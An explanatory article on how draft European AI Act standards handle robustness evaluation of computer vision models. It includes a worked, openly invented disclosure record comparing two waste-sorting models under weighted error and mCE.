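The standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing standards to support the European Union's AI Act. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a draft known as prEN 18281, covers the evaluation of computer vision systems. It requires that "the computation of every quantitative metric shall be fully reproducible." It also lists details that testers must report for some metrics, such as the number of confidence bins for the expected calibration error, which compares a model's confidence with its accuracy, and the matching threshold for an object-tracking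 metric.

The draft's list of metrics includes PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS, so a tester could cite common definitions for measured strength. But a definition can still omit a choice that affects the score. The draft defines the FID by its formula and the network that extracts the features, but it doesn't mention the resizing method, which alone produced a score of 4.4 between two copies of the same photographs.

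European work on robustness is at an earlier stage. The March 2026 draft of prEN 18281 refers readers to prEN 18229-2 for robustness. The German standards institute DIN still lists that document under the title "Accuracy and robustness", but the abstract in its *AI trustworthiness framework* entry for the document is now about transparency. In August 2026, the committee began separate projects for accuracy and robustness, which DIN lists as Parts 4 and 5. The committee seems to have split the subject, and if so, the reference in prEN 18281 will need updating. Testers can't yet rely on a European standard for what a robustness report should contain.

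*Lost in Vagueness* (2025) argues that the relevant corruptions depend on the use case, the data and the model, and that standards for all sectors are unlikely to be enough on their own. This is a good reason not to require the same corruptions for road cameras and medical scanners, but a weaker objection to common disclosure rules, because reports on both can use the same headings.

### A completed disclosure record

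Imagine a recycling plant that wants a model to sort waste into 12 categories, using photographs from a camera above a conveyor belt. A laboratory tests two finished models, P and Q, and publishes the record below. All the figures are invented. The last column is for a second laboratory whose scores someone wants to compare with these:

- "Match" means that the choice has to be the same.
- "State" means that it may differ as long as the laboratory reports it.
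- "Recalculate" means that a reader can repair a difference afterwards from the published error rates.

| Choice | Entry | Second test |
|---|---|---|
| Corruptions and reasons | Gaussian noise (dim night shifts), motion blur (moving belt), low light (failing lamps), JPEG compression (slow link to the camera) | Recalculate on the shared corruptions |
| Parameters, levels 1 to 3 | Noise: standard deviation 0.04, 0.08, 0.12. Blur: 4, 8, 12 pixels along the belt. Low light: brightness times 0.6, 0.4, 0.2. JPEG: quality 60, 40, 20 | Match |
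| Measured strength | Noise: PSNR 28.1, 22.2, 18.9 decibels and LPIPS 0.12, 0.33, 0.43. Other corruptions in an attached file. Tolerance: 0.5 decibels and 0.02 | Match within the tolerance |
| Weights and formula | Weighted average of error rates: noise 20%, blur 50%, low light 20%, JPEG 10%, from one month of plant records. Equal weights for levels | Recalculate |
| Reference model | None in the main score. Errors of one ResNet-50 supplied for calculating mCE | Recalculate |
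| Preprocessing | Pillow decodes and resizes to 224 × 224 pixels (bicubic, no crop), then the corruption code runs | Match |
| File format | Raw arrays with checksums, no further compression | Match |
| Versions | Pillow 11.3.0, PyTorch 2.8.0, corruption code 1.2 | State, and check the measured strength |
| Seeds | Five noise draws per picture, each seed calculated from file name, corruption, level and draw number | State |
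| Sample | 4,000 photographs from 40 days, with a public list of file names | Match for a paired comparison, otherwise state |
| Results per corruption | Table below, with every level in an attached file | State |
| Intervals | Q's weighted error is 2.0 points lower than P's, 95% interval 1.1 to 2.9, from resampling whole days | State |

The laboratory resamples whole days because photographs from the same day share lighting and dirt, and treating them as independent would make the interval too narrow.

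The results per corruption are what make the repairs possible. These are error rates in percent, averaged over the three levels:

| | Noise | Blur | Low light | JPEG | Plant's weighted error | mCE, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 40 | 32 | 20 | 16 | 29.6 | 100 |
| Model P | 20 | 24 | 12 | 10 | 19.4 | 61.9 |
| Model Q | 28 | 16 | 13 | 12 | 17.4 | 65.0 |

Q is better for the plant because the plant gives motion blur half of the weight, but P is better by the usual mCE. Anyone who disagrees with the plant's weights can change them and recompute the ranking in a minute, without running a model.

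Suppose a second laboratory tests another model, R, on the same photographs and corruptions but saves the corrupted images as JPEG files. It uses the same ResNet-50 as the reference and reports only an mCE of 63. R can't be ranked against P and Q from this score, although it lies between theirs, because no calculation can remove the effect of the extra compression. Someone has to run R on the raw arrays, or run P, Q and the ResNet-50 on the second laboratory's files. Even if the formats had matched, the plant couldn't have calculated R's score with its own weights, because the second laboratory didn't publish the error for each corruption.

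If the second laboratory had also tested P and Q on its own files, readers could compare how the two laboratories ranked those models despite the different format. A reversal would suggest that the compression affects P and Q unequally, provided that the lead in each laboratory was larger than its uncertainty.
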